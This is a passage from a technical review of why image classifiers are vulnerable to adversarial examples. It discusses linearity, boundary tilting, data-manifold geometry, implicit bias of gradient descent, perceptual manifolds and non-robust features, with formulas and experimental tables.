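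The measurement rules out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example share a facet, but it is weaker evidence against a looser one. Only the gradient's component along the line affects the score on the way to the boundary, so the hundreds or thousands of other components can change completely without slowing the attack. The fast gradient sign method found wrong labels along these lines, so the gradient at the image pointed in a useful direction even though it described the function poorly further out.

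*Geometry Is Not Robustness* notes that the one-step attack underestimates how vulnerable networks are. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, further steps could not improve on the first. Curvature therefore helps the attacker, at least on some images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, some with repeated attacks and others with a simple penalty on the gradient at each training image. They then attacked all the networks with many small steps. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of its gradient, however it had been trained. The gradient penalty balanced accuracy and robustness as well as training on repeated attacks did. Perturbations were limited to 0.5% of the brightness scale, a sixth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation gets worse with distance, so curvature may matter more at the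 usual limit.

Adversarially trained networks pose a different problem for the claim that networks are too linear. They are harder to fool than standard networks, although they should be easier to fool if linearity itself caused the vulnerability. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have flatter boundaries, and Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer facets in them along lines of the same length.

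This result is consistent with the formula ε‖w‖₁, in which the damage depends on the size of the weights, so a straight but shallow function is robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small budgets, training on one-step adversarial examples amounts to adding a penalty on ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁. Adversarial training can therefore make the function both straighter and less steep, and the reduced steepness protects it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* offers some support from small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similarly stable gradient directions during an attack, but their robust accuracy differed substantially.

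This reply gives up the idea that more nonlinear networks would generally be safer, but a robust network still cannot be linear everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training image and also give different outputs for different images. A network with hidden layers can do both if its scores change mainly in the space between the classes.

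## The view that training leaves most directions unconstrained

A linear classifier has adversarial examples when its weights differ from the features that define the classes. However, the fact that many small changes add up does not explain why training would produce such weights. According to one family of explanations, the training images do little to prevent them. Natural images vary in relatively few directions of the input space and hardly at all in the others. The training labels determine how a network's scores change along those few directions. Along the others, the scores depend on the random initial weights and on the kind of solution that training tends to reach.

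### How few directions natural images use

Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional part of the input space, which they call the data manifold. A sheet of paper in a room is a simple example of a manifold. It is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional space, and a step perpendicular to the sheet leads off it. Similarly, an off-manifold perturbation produces an image unlike any natural one, such as a photograph with a faint computed pattern on top, while an on-manifold perturbation produces another natural-looking image.

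Principal component analysis gives a rough count of the directions in which images vary. It finds the direction in which a collection of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, the numbers are 86 and 153 out of 784. The manifold may have even fewer dimensions, because a curved surface can extend in more directions than it has dimensions.

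### A tilted boundary that makes no mistakes

Tanay and Griffin showed how a classifier can be accurate but fragile if it relies on a direction in which the data barely vary. For example, images might have only two coordinates, with every image in the first class at (1, 0.01) and every image in the second at (−1, −0.01). The rule x₁ > 0 labels both classes correctly, and its boundary is 1 unit from each point.

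The rule x₁ + 200x₂ > 0 is also always right, since its score is 3 at the first point and −3 at the second. But its weight vector, (1, 200), has a length of about 200, so the boundary is only 3/200 = 0.015 from each point. Lowering x₂ from 0.01 to −0.006 at the first point changes the rule's output to the second class, although the two points are 2 apart. Both rules would give the same results in any test on images from these classes. If x₂ were exactly 0 in every image, its weight could take any value without changing those results.

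Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting: the boundary rotates towards the data along a direction of low variance. They worked out how many labels change as it rotates. Let r be the standard deviation of the data along the low-variance direction divided by their standard deviation along the original one. If the data follow a bell curve in both directions, and the tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of images that change label is

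(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)].

A rotation from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images when r = 1/1000, and of none when r = 0.

To measure how much such a rotation harms robustness, they compare a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. A flat boundary that passes through the midpoint between the two class averages, at an angle δ to the nearest-centroid boundary, is cos δ times as far from each average as the nearest-centroid boundary is. At 81 degrees, this factor is 0.16.

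Their experiments suggest that training can produce large tilts. They trained linear support vector machines to separate MNIST 3s from 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The tilt angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees with weak ones. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. With weak penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the adversarial perturbations came to look like fine noise, as they do for deep networks.

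Rescaling the data before training so that every direction had the same variance produced an extreme case. The penalty no longer protected the classifier, because it was now no larger for using a direction that originally had almost no variance than for using any other. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but its adversarial examples were about 10⁻¹⁸ away from the digits, and even random noise could change its classifications.

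Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of boundary tilting, caused by overfitting to accidental features of the training images. The role they give to low-variance directions is more convincing than the role they give to overfitting. In their digit experiments, the classifiers that tilted most did worse on new digits, whereas the fragile photograph classifiers are highly accurate on new photographs. Tanay and Griffin's formula also shows that a tilt need not reduce accuracy, so it could arise without overfitting.

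### Weights that training never changes

The support vector machines never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all, because doing so would not have helped them fit the training set. Neural networks differ because they start from random weights. Melamed and colleagues proved what happens to these weights in a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

whose sign is the label. They trained only the first-layer weights wᵢ in their analysis, and assumed that all the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin.

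A step of gradient descent changes each wᵢ by a weighted sum of training images. If the images all lie in the subspace, every such sum does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part does not affect the output for any image in the subspace, so neither training accuracy nor test accuracy depends on it. An attacker can use it to change the output by moving an image out of the subspace.

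Suppose that the images have d coordinates and do not vary in ℓ directions, and that k of the m hidden units are active at an image. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient's component perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If CIFAR-10 lay exactly in its 216 leading directions and half the units were active, this would be about 0.48, whatever the network had learned. They also proved that a single direction perpendicular to the data works for every image, and only the step length depends on the image.

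The enlarged photographs of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are an example, because no training image varies along the differences between copies of a pixel.

The theorems describe what happens as images grow, and they give little information about images of a particular size. Melamed and colleagues argue that the margin at the least certain training images stays below roughly (log d)², so the perturbation is small compared with an image of length √d. But for d = 3,072, (log d)² is about 64, which is larger than √d, about 55. The theorem on the single direction also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which for CIFAR-10 images allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this limit as a weakness of their proof technique rather than of the idea, and their experiments with deeper networks showed similar effects.

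The analysis suggests two ways to reduce the perpendicular gradient. One is to use smaller starting weights, since this gradient is proportional to their size. The other is to penalize the squared weights, which multiplies the leftover parts by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001, these parts shrink to 1% of their original size after about 46,000 steps.

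Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to their 32 leading directions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data's subspace, and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations. Attacks confined to that subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before.

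Weights left over from initialization are unlikely to be the main cause in photograph classifiers. Developers commonly train these networks with a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks leftover weights, and the networks are still fragile. Natural images also vary a little in most directions. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of data on curved manifolds as an open problem.

This view also has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. If two networks start from different random weights, what remains of those weights in the unconstrained directions is unrelated. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation aimed at what remains in one network should have little effect on the other. An explanation of transfer therefore has to involve something that the networks have in common.

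### A training bias within the data's own directions

The data and the training method are two things that networks can share. Many different networks can fit the same training images perfectly, and gradient descent favours some of them over others even when nobody adds a penalty. Researchers call this preference its implicit bias. For a class of ReLU networks, Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once the training loss is small enough, further training drives the direction of the weights θ towards a candidate solution of the problem

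minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training image.

A candidate solution here is a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a minimum. It need not be the best solution.

A large margin for small weights makes a linear classifier robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it can make a network with one hidden layer non-robust. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result from training images to new images and to much larger training sets.

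Frei and colleagues consider images that form k clusters, each with a single label. The average image of each cluster has length √d, and the averages are nearly perpendicular. A robust network for these images has one hidden unit per cluster, which responds to that cluster and stays at zero for the others. Only one unit is active near any image, so the gradient is small, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length on the order of √d to change the label.

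Gradient descent leads to a different network. If each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) is enough to change nearly every label. Ignoring constants, with 100 clusters this is a tenth of the distance the robust network would require.

A linear classifier shows where the factor √k comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of the average images of all clusters, counted as positive for one class and negative for the other, divided by d. If the averages are exactly perpendicular, an image at the centre of a cluster gets a score of 1 or −1, which comes entirely from its own cluster. But an attacker can change the image along all k averages at once. The weight vector has length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) away from the image. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network is also sensitive to all the cluster directions at once,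 though it is not linear.

This perturbation is a combination of the cluster averages, so it lies within the directions spanned by the data. In the earlier theorem, Vardi and colleagues similarly construct the perturbation from a signed sum of the training images. Training labels therefore leave the network partly unconstrained within these directions as well as perpendicular to them, because the labels determine the network's classifications at the clusters but not how steeply its scores change between clusters.

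The result also explains transfer in this setting. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works against every network that training might converge to, whatever its width or starting weights. Vardi and colleagues' theorem applies only when there are few training images relative to the number of coordinates, but in their experiments the same perturbation changed almost all labels in much larger training sets.

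*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a related bias, in which gradient descent learns averages of several features instead of the individual features, and presents it as a reason why trained networks are not robust. However, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient descent with infinitely small steps learns robust classifiers for some clusters with perpendicular averages. That arrangement is close to the one Frei and colleagues studied, so the outcome must depend on other details of the network or the training.

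All these proofs use simple data. Under Frei and colleagues' assumptions, a linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly, which is far from true of photographs. The theorems establish that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one is available, but they do not show how much of the fragility of photograph classifiers arises this way.

### The dimpled manifold model

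Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model of how the decision boundary moves during training. The data manifold is pictured as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with clusters of cat images and clusters of guacamole images spread across it. According to the model, the trained boundary is another sheet that lies almost flat against the manifold, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than a set of vertical walls between the clusters, as one might expect.

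The boundary reaches its final shape in two phases. It starts in a random position, far above the manifold in some places and far below it in others. Wherever an image is on the wrong side, training pushes the boundary towards that image, and so towards the manifold. This "clinging" phase is usually fast. In the slower "dimpling" phase, training presses shallow dents into the boundary so that each cluster of images ends up on the correct side.

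The nearest image with a different label is then a short step straight up or down. This step is perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole images, so the perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop scores that change steeply perpendicular to the manifold because this makes training easier. When the score changes quickly in the vertical direction, shallow dents are enough to separate neighbouring clusters.

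Under this model, adversarial training deepens the dents. Once they are deep enough, the shortest path from an image to the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so the perturbations for robust networks should partly resemble the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a similar prediction based on boundary tilting. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, and reports that adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks lie closer to the manifold.

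Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. The boundary is easy to see in these examples, but the data has only one perpendicular direction, so two networks can differ only in which side is "up". A CIFAR-10 image has thousands of directions perpendicular to the manifold. Even if two networks' boundaries both stay close to it, their steepest directions might have little in common, and the model does not explain why perturbations that fool one network should also fool the other.

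The argument that training is easier when scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold also cannot hold for every manifold. If the manifold is a flat subspace through the origin, as in Melamed and colleagues' proof, the perpendicular weights have no effect on any training image, so they cannot help to separate the clusters. They can help only if the manifold is curved or shifted away from the origin, so that training images have some component along the steep directions.

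### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The most direct objection to an explanation based on off-manifold directions is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. But it still found images that the classifier got wrong when it searched only the manifold, which it approximated with a generative network where necessary. The paper concludes that leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation.

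The two kinds of examples seem to have different causes. Robustness to on-manifold examples was closely related to accuracy on new images, and training on such examples improved that accuracy. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* therefore treats them as generalisation errors, which a search along the manifold can find because the network has not learned the classes perfectly. Better accuracy from more training data did not by itself reduce robustness to ordinary attacks. The objection refutes the claim that all adversarial examples are off-manifold, but the nearest ones may still usually be.

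Ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but this is weaker support for the view than it appears, because almost any perturbation does. If the manifold has 20 dimensions around a CIFAR-10 image, typically only √(20/3,072), or about 8%, of a random perturbation's length lies along the manifold. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold, yet it rarely changes the label. To change the label, a perturbation must also follow a direction in which the scores are steep, and an explanation has to account for this steepness.

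### How far a class extends from random noise

Salvatore and colleagues look beyond the neighbourhood of natural images to all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, which for CIFAR-10 means a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise in which each colour value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They then change the image step by step along the gradient that raises the logarithm of the class's probability. After each step they clip values outside the permitted range, and they stop when the probability passes 0.9. Their estimates for CIFAR-10 use a million samples.

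They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the ratio is 10. If all directions carry equal variance, it equals the number of coordinates. The table compares the network's samples with natural images of the same classes.

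| Network | Coordinates | Network's samples | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, larger images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, about twice the typical similarity between a photograph of a cat and the text "an image of a cat". A string of meaningless letters gave nearly the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

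Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this exponential misalignment and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples, because a region that fills most of the input space must pass close to any image.

They support the last step with a model in which the region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space. Both the ellipsoid's centre and the image are random points, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. The average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is then approximately

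(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The formula follows from splitting the difference between the image and the centre into two parts. Each coordinate of a random point has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such points has a variance of 1/6 per coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the difference is typically √(d/6) long, and the ellipsoid covers roughly R of that length.

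For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. With radii between 6 and 30, it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. The formula gives only about 11 in the full-dimensional case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows that a random point gets closer as the dimension rises, but not that it gets close enough for an adversarial example.

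### Tests across networks

If the hypothesis is right, robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower-dimensional and further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. The participation ratio, which measures dimension, fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was close to zero for the networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. The same trends appeared in a group of ImageNet networks.

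The samples also changed in appearance. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer", which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the classes gave recognisable samples. Even in the most robust networks, the directions in which samples varied most overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance.

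### What the dimension figures measure

A nonempty perceptual manifold, as defined, always has the full dimension of the input space. By the continuity argument that ruled out dense errors, all permitted images close enough to a member also belong to the manifold, and these images vary in all 3,072 directions. This is true of both the standard network and the most robust one; robustness widens the region around an image without reducing its dimension.

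The images that a person would confidently call a cat probably have full dimension too, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a trace of noise is added in any direction. The figure of about 10 comes from a collection of photographs, so the comparison is between everything a network accepts and a small part of what people accept.

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of samples spreads across directions, not the dimension of the region they come from. For example, if natural images have a participation ratio of 10 and each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 spreads the images in all 3,072 directions but raises the ratio only to about 10.3. A region can have full dimension and a low participation ratio, so the ratio cannot support a claim about exponential differences in volume.

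For the standard network, the ratio mostly reflects the starting noise. The reported value is about 3,060, and a million images of pure uniform noise would give about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The search reached high confidence after changing the noise so little that its spread hardly changed.

Starting the search from photographs instead of noise would probably give a very different participation ratio for the same region. In a standard network, the endpoints would be photographs with barely visible changes, so their participation ratio would be close to that of ordinary photographs. Salvatore and colleagues ran the search from natural images of other classes to measure distances, and found that these were slightly shorter than the distances from noise.

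The samples are still evidence that, in a standard network, a typical noise image lies close to images that the network confidently assigns to each class, just as a typical photograph does. This is consistent with the view that training on natural images leaves a network's outputs on other images largely unconstrained. The finding describes the vulnerability over a much larger part of the input space, but does not by itself explain it.

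One would also expect robust accuracy, distance and participation ratio to move together across the 18 networks whether or not dimension is the cause, because all three depend on how much a small change to the image can raise a class's probability. Uniform noise has a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256, so a search that covers a squared distance of 600 can replace much of the original noise with patterns that many samples share, which lowers the participation ratio. A search that stops almost at once changes too little of the noise to have this effect.

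The fixed threshold of 0.9 may strengthen the trend. When standard networks classify a CIFAR-10 image correctly, they often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks give it 0.6 to 0.7. The threshold is therefore unusually high for a robust network, and the search has to go further to reach it. A robust network's perceptual manifold may also exclude many test images that the network classifies correctly.

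Adversarial training, the main way to make networks robust, could reduce the participation ratio as a side effect of making the scores less steep. To test whether a lower ratio itself makes networks more robust, researchers would have to lower it by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

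## The view that networks rely on predictive patterns people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the steepness in a network's scores comes from learning patterns that help it predict the training labels. Explanations based on unconstrained directions instead treat the steepness as something the training data failed to prevent. A network is trained only to produce correct labels, so it uses any pattern that helps to predict them. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but training does not favour these over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. If a small change to the pixels can reverse the texture, an attacker can change the network's answer while leaving the ears and tail in place. On this view, the network is responding correctly to a pattern that does predict "cat" in ordinary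 photographs.

### Useful features and robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already given a simple example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. Each one alone barely predicts the label, but the noise cancels in their average. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the first coordinate does.

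An attacker who shifts each of the d weak coordinates by 2η against the label changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. For d = 3,072 this shift is only about 0.11, far too small to change the sign of the first coordinate. Many tiny changes add up, as in the linear explanation. But the example also explains why the classifier gives weight to the weak coordinates, since using them makes it more accurate.

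Ilyas and colleagues generalised the example. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E stands for the average over images x and their labels y. The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label well. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

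E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed at x, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

In the example with d = 3,072 and a budget of 2η per coordinate, an attack lowers the usefulness of the first coordinate from 0.90 to 0.79 and that of the rescaled average from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training favours the average because it is based only on usefulness without an attack, while adversarial training is based on usefulness under attack and so favours the first coordinate.

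### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Nobody can list all the features in a collection of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks in place of a list. Their first experiment tested whether ordinary training produces a robust network after the non-robust features are removed from the training images.

They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and treated the activations of its last hidden layer, g(x), as the features it uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

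‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂.

The rebuilt image xᵣ produces nearly the same activations as x and is given x's label. Its other features should come from the random starting image and so have no systematic connection with the label. The group then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images from the activations of a standard network.

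| Training images and method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A classifier trained on the images rebuilt from the robust network was partly robust, even without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at the smaller budget stayed at about 48% even when the group attacked it with up to 2,500 steps. The result was the same when the new classifier had a different architecture from the robust network, so the rebuilt images did not just encode the robust network's weights.

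Much of the robustness did not carry over, especially at the larger budget. One reason is that rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 77% on its training images, 62% on rebuilt images it had not seen, and 48% on ordinary test images.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes only that no standard ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design, makes a network fragile on every dataset, since the same ingredients produced some robustness here. It does not claim that the data alone cause the vulnerability.

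### Images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. The group chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, to make a standard network assign it to that class. They then stored the altered image in a new training set under the target label. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat" in this set, although people still see a dog.

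They made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each image's target class at random. In the other, they gave every image the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. For these larger images, they allowed changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 3.

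| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column is harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 classes in the restricted collection are dog breeds. If the test images keep this proportion, a classifier that always answers "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

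The CIFAR-10 results are surprising because a person who learned from these images would learn the wrong labels. They also contradict the idea that perturbations only exploit quirks of one network. If the first network gave a large weight to a pattern unrelated to the classes in real photographs, the perturbations would contain that pattern, and the new network could learn to link it with the new labels. But this link would not help it classify ordinary test images, so its accuracy would stay near the level of guessing.

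The fixed rule makes the test harder because the new network could fit its training set perfectly by using visible shapes and labeling every dog as the next class. A network that did this would get every ordinary test image wrong. The new network matched the correct test labels on 43.7% of images, but matched labels shifted by the same rule on only 16.2%. It had therefore relied more on the faint patterns than on the shapes, even though both predicted the training labels.

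The fixed rule also removes a flaw in the random version. Engstrom and colleagues describe a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can shift by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the new label, and the shift gives it a slight correlation in the right direction. A network could learn from this correlation alone. Under the fixed rule, a cat relabeled as a "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so learning from this feature would push the network toward wrong answers on ordinary images.

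A control with a robust network fits this account. When the group computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool, the images contained little of the new class. Under the fixed rule, the new network scored 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned the shapes. With random labels it still reached 25.2%, which suggests that robust features contribute something to the random version.

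Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five collections of small medical images. The new networks did well above chance on ordinary test images from every collection. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Since the targets were random, a small part of this accuracy could again come from robust features. When the group blurred the images, changed their contrast or distorted them in other ways, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance in every collection except the X-rays. The faint patterns are therefore predictive mainly in images that closely resemble the training data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that faint patterns can also mislead a standard network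 on unaltered photographs that robust networks classify correctly.

The experiments show that standard attacks alter patterns that help to classify real images, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some come from overfitting or other faults. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the relabelling result to useful features that overlap inside the network.

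### A model with two bell curves

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve with formulas. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes the shape of both clouds. Ordinary training finds the μ and Σ under which the data are most probable, and the classifier labels x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. In the simplest case, Σ just lists the variance along each coordinate, so the weight of each coordinate is its entry in μ divided by its variance.

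For example, let the centres be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second coordinate differs little between the classes, but it varies even less within each class. Used alone, it gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first coordinate. The classifier's weights are 1 and 40, and its accuracy is 98.7%. The boundary is only 0.125 from each centre, although the centres are 2 apart. The geometry is the same as in boundary tilting, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new data, so the tilt is not a result of overfitting.

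The matrix Σ⁻¹ defines a way of measuring distance, called the Mahalanobis distance:

√( (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′) ).

The classifier measures differences in standard deviations, so it treats a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate and a step of 2 along the first as equally large, since both are two standard deviations long. In ℓ2 distance, which stands in for human judgment here, the step along the second coordinate is 20 times shorter. An attacker limited in ℓ2 distance can therefore make a larger change, as the classifier measures it, by moving along the second coordinate.

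Ilyas and colleagues calculated the gain for an attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for the size of the perturbation. Ignoring constant factors, the loss rises by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of coordinates and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the rise is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the learned distance is then proportional to ℓ2. With C = 20 and two coordinates, variances of 1 and 1 give a rise of 0.22, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 3.05. The loss in this theorem measures how improbable a point is under its own class, so the formula does not directly count wrong labels.

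Robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ is zero, Σᵣ equals Σ. Taking 1/λ = 0.1 in the example corresponds to perturbations about 0.3 long. The variance that the classifier assigns to the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of the second from 0.0025 to 0.117, a 47-fold increase. Robust training thus treats the second coordinate as much noisier than it is. The two weights become almost equal and the boundary moves out to 0.77 from each centre, but accuracy drops to 86%.

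Conclusions from such simple data may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier for two classes with bell-shaped distributions can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered data even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which does not happen on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study a model somewhat closer to real networks, a two-layer convolutional network. They prove that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features and that adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. But they assume that the data contain both kinds, with robust features sparse and non-robust ones dense, so the proof does not show that photographs have this structure.

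### What the view predicts

The first prediction is that perturbations transfer between networks. If the faint patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar images should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all of these networks. The explanation based on leftover random weights gives no reason to expect this. If the view is right, the architectures that learn most from the relabelled images should also be the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship across five architectures.

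If this view is right, the gradients of robust networks should also look meaningful to people. A standard network's gradient usually looks like noise because it includes all the faint patterns that affect the scores. Adversarial training suppresses these patterns, so a robust network's gradient should resemble the visible parts of the object, as Tsipras and colleagues observed. In the two-coordinate example, the angle between the gradient and the line joining the class centres falls from 83 degrees after ordinary training to 40 degrees after robust training. Ilyas and colleagues infer that an explanation of a standard network's decision cannot be both faithful and easy for people to understand, because an explanation that people can understand has to leave out patterns the network uses.

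More robustness does not always make gradients more meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of natural images. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. Strongly limiting a network's sensitivity to pixel changes probably also suppresses some patterns that people use.

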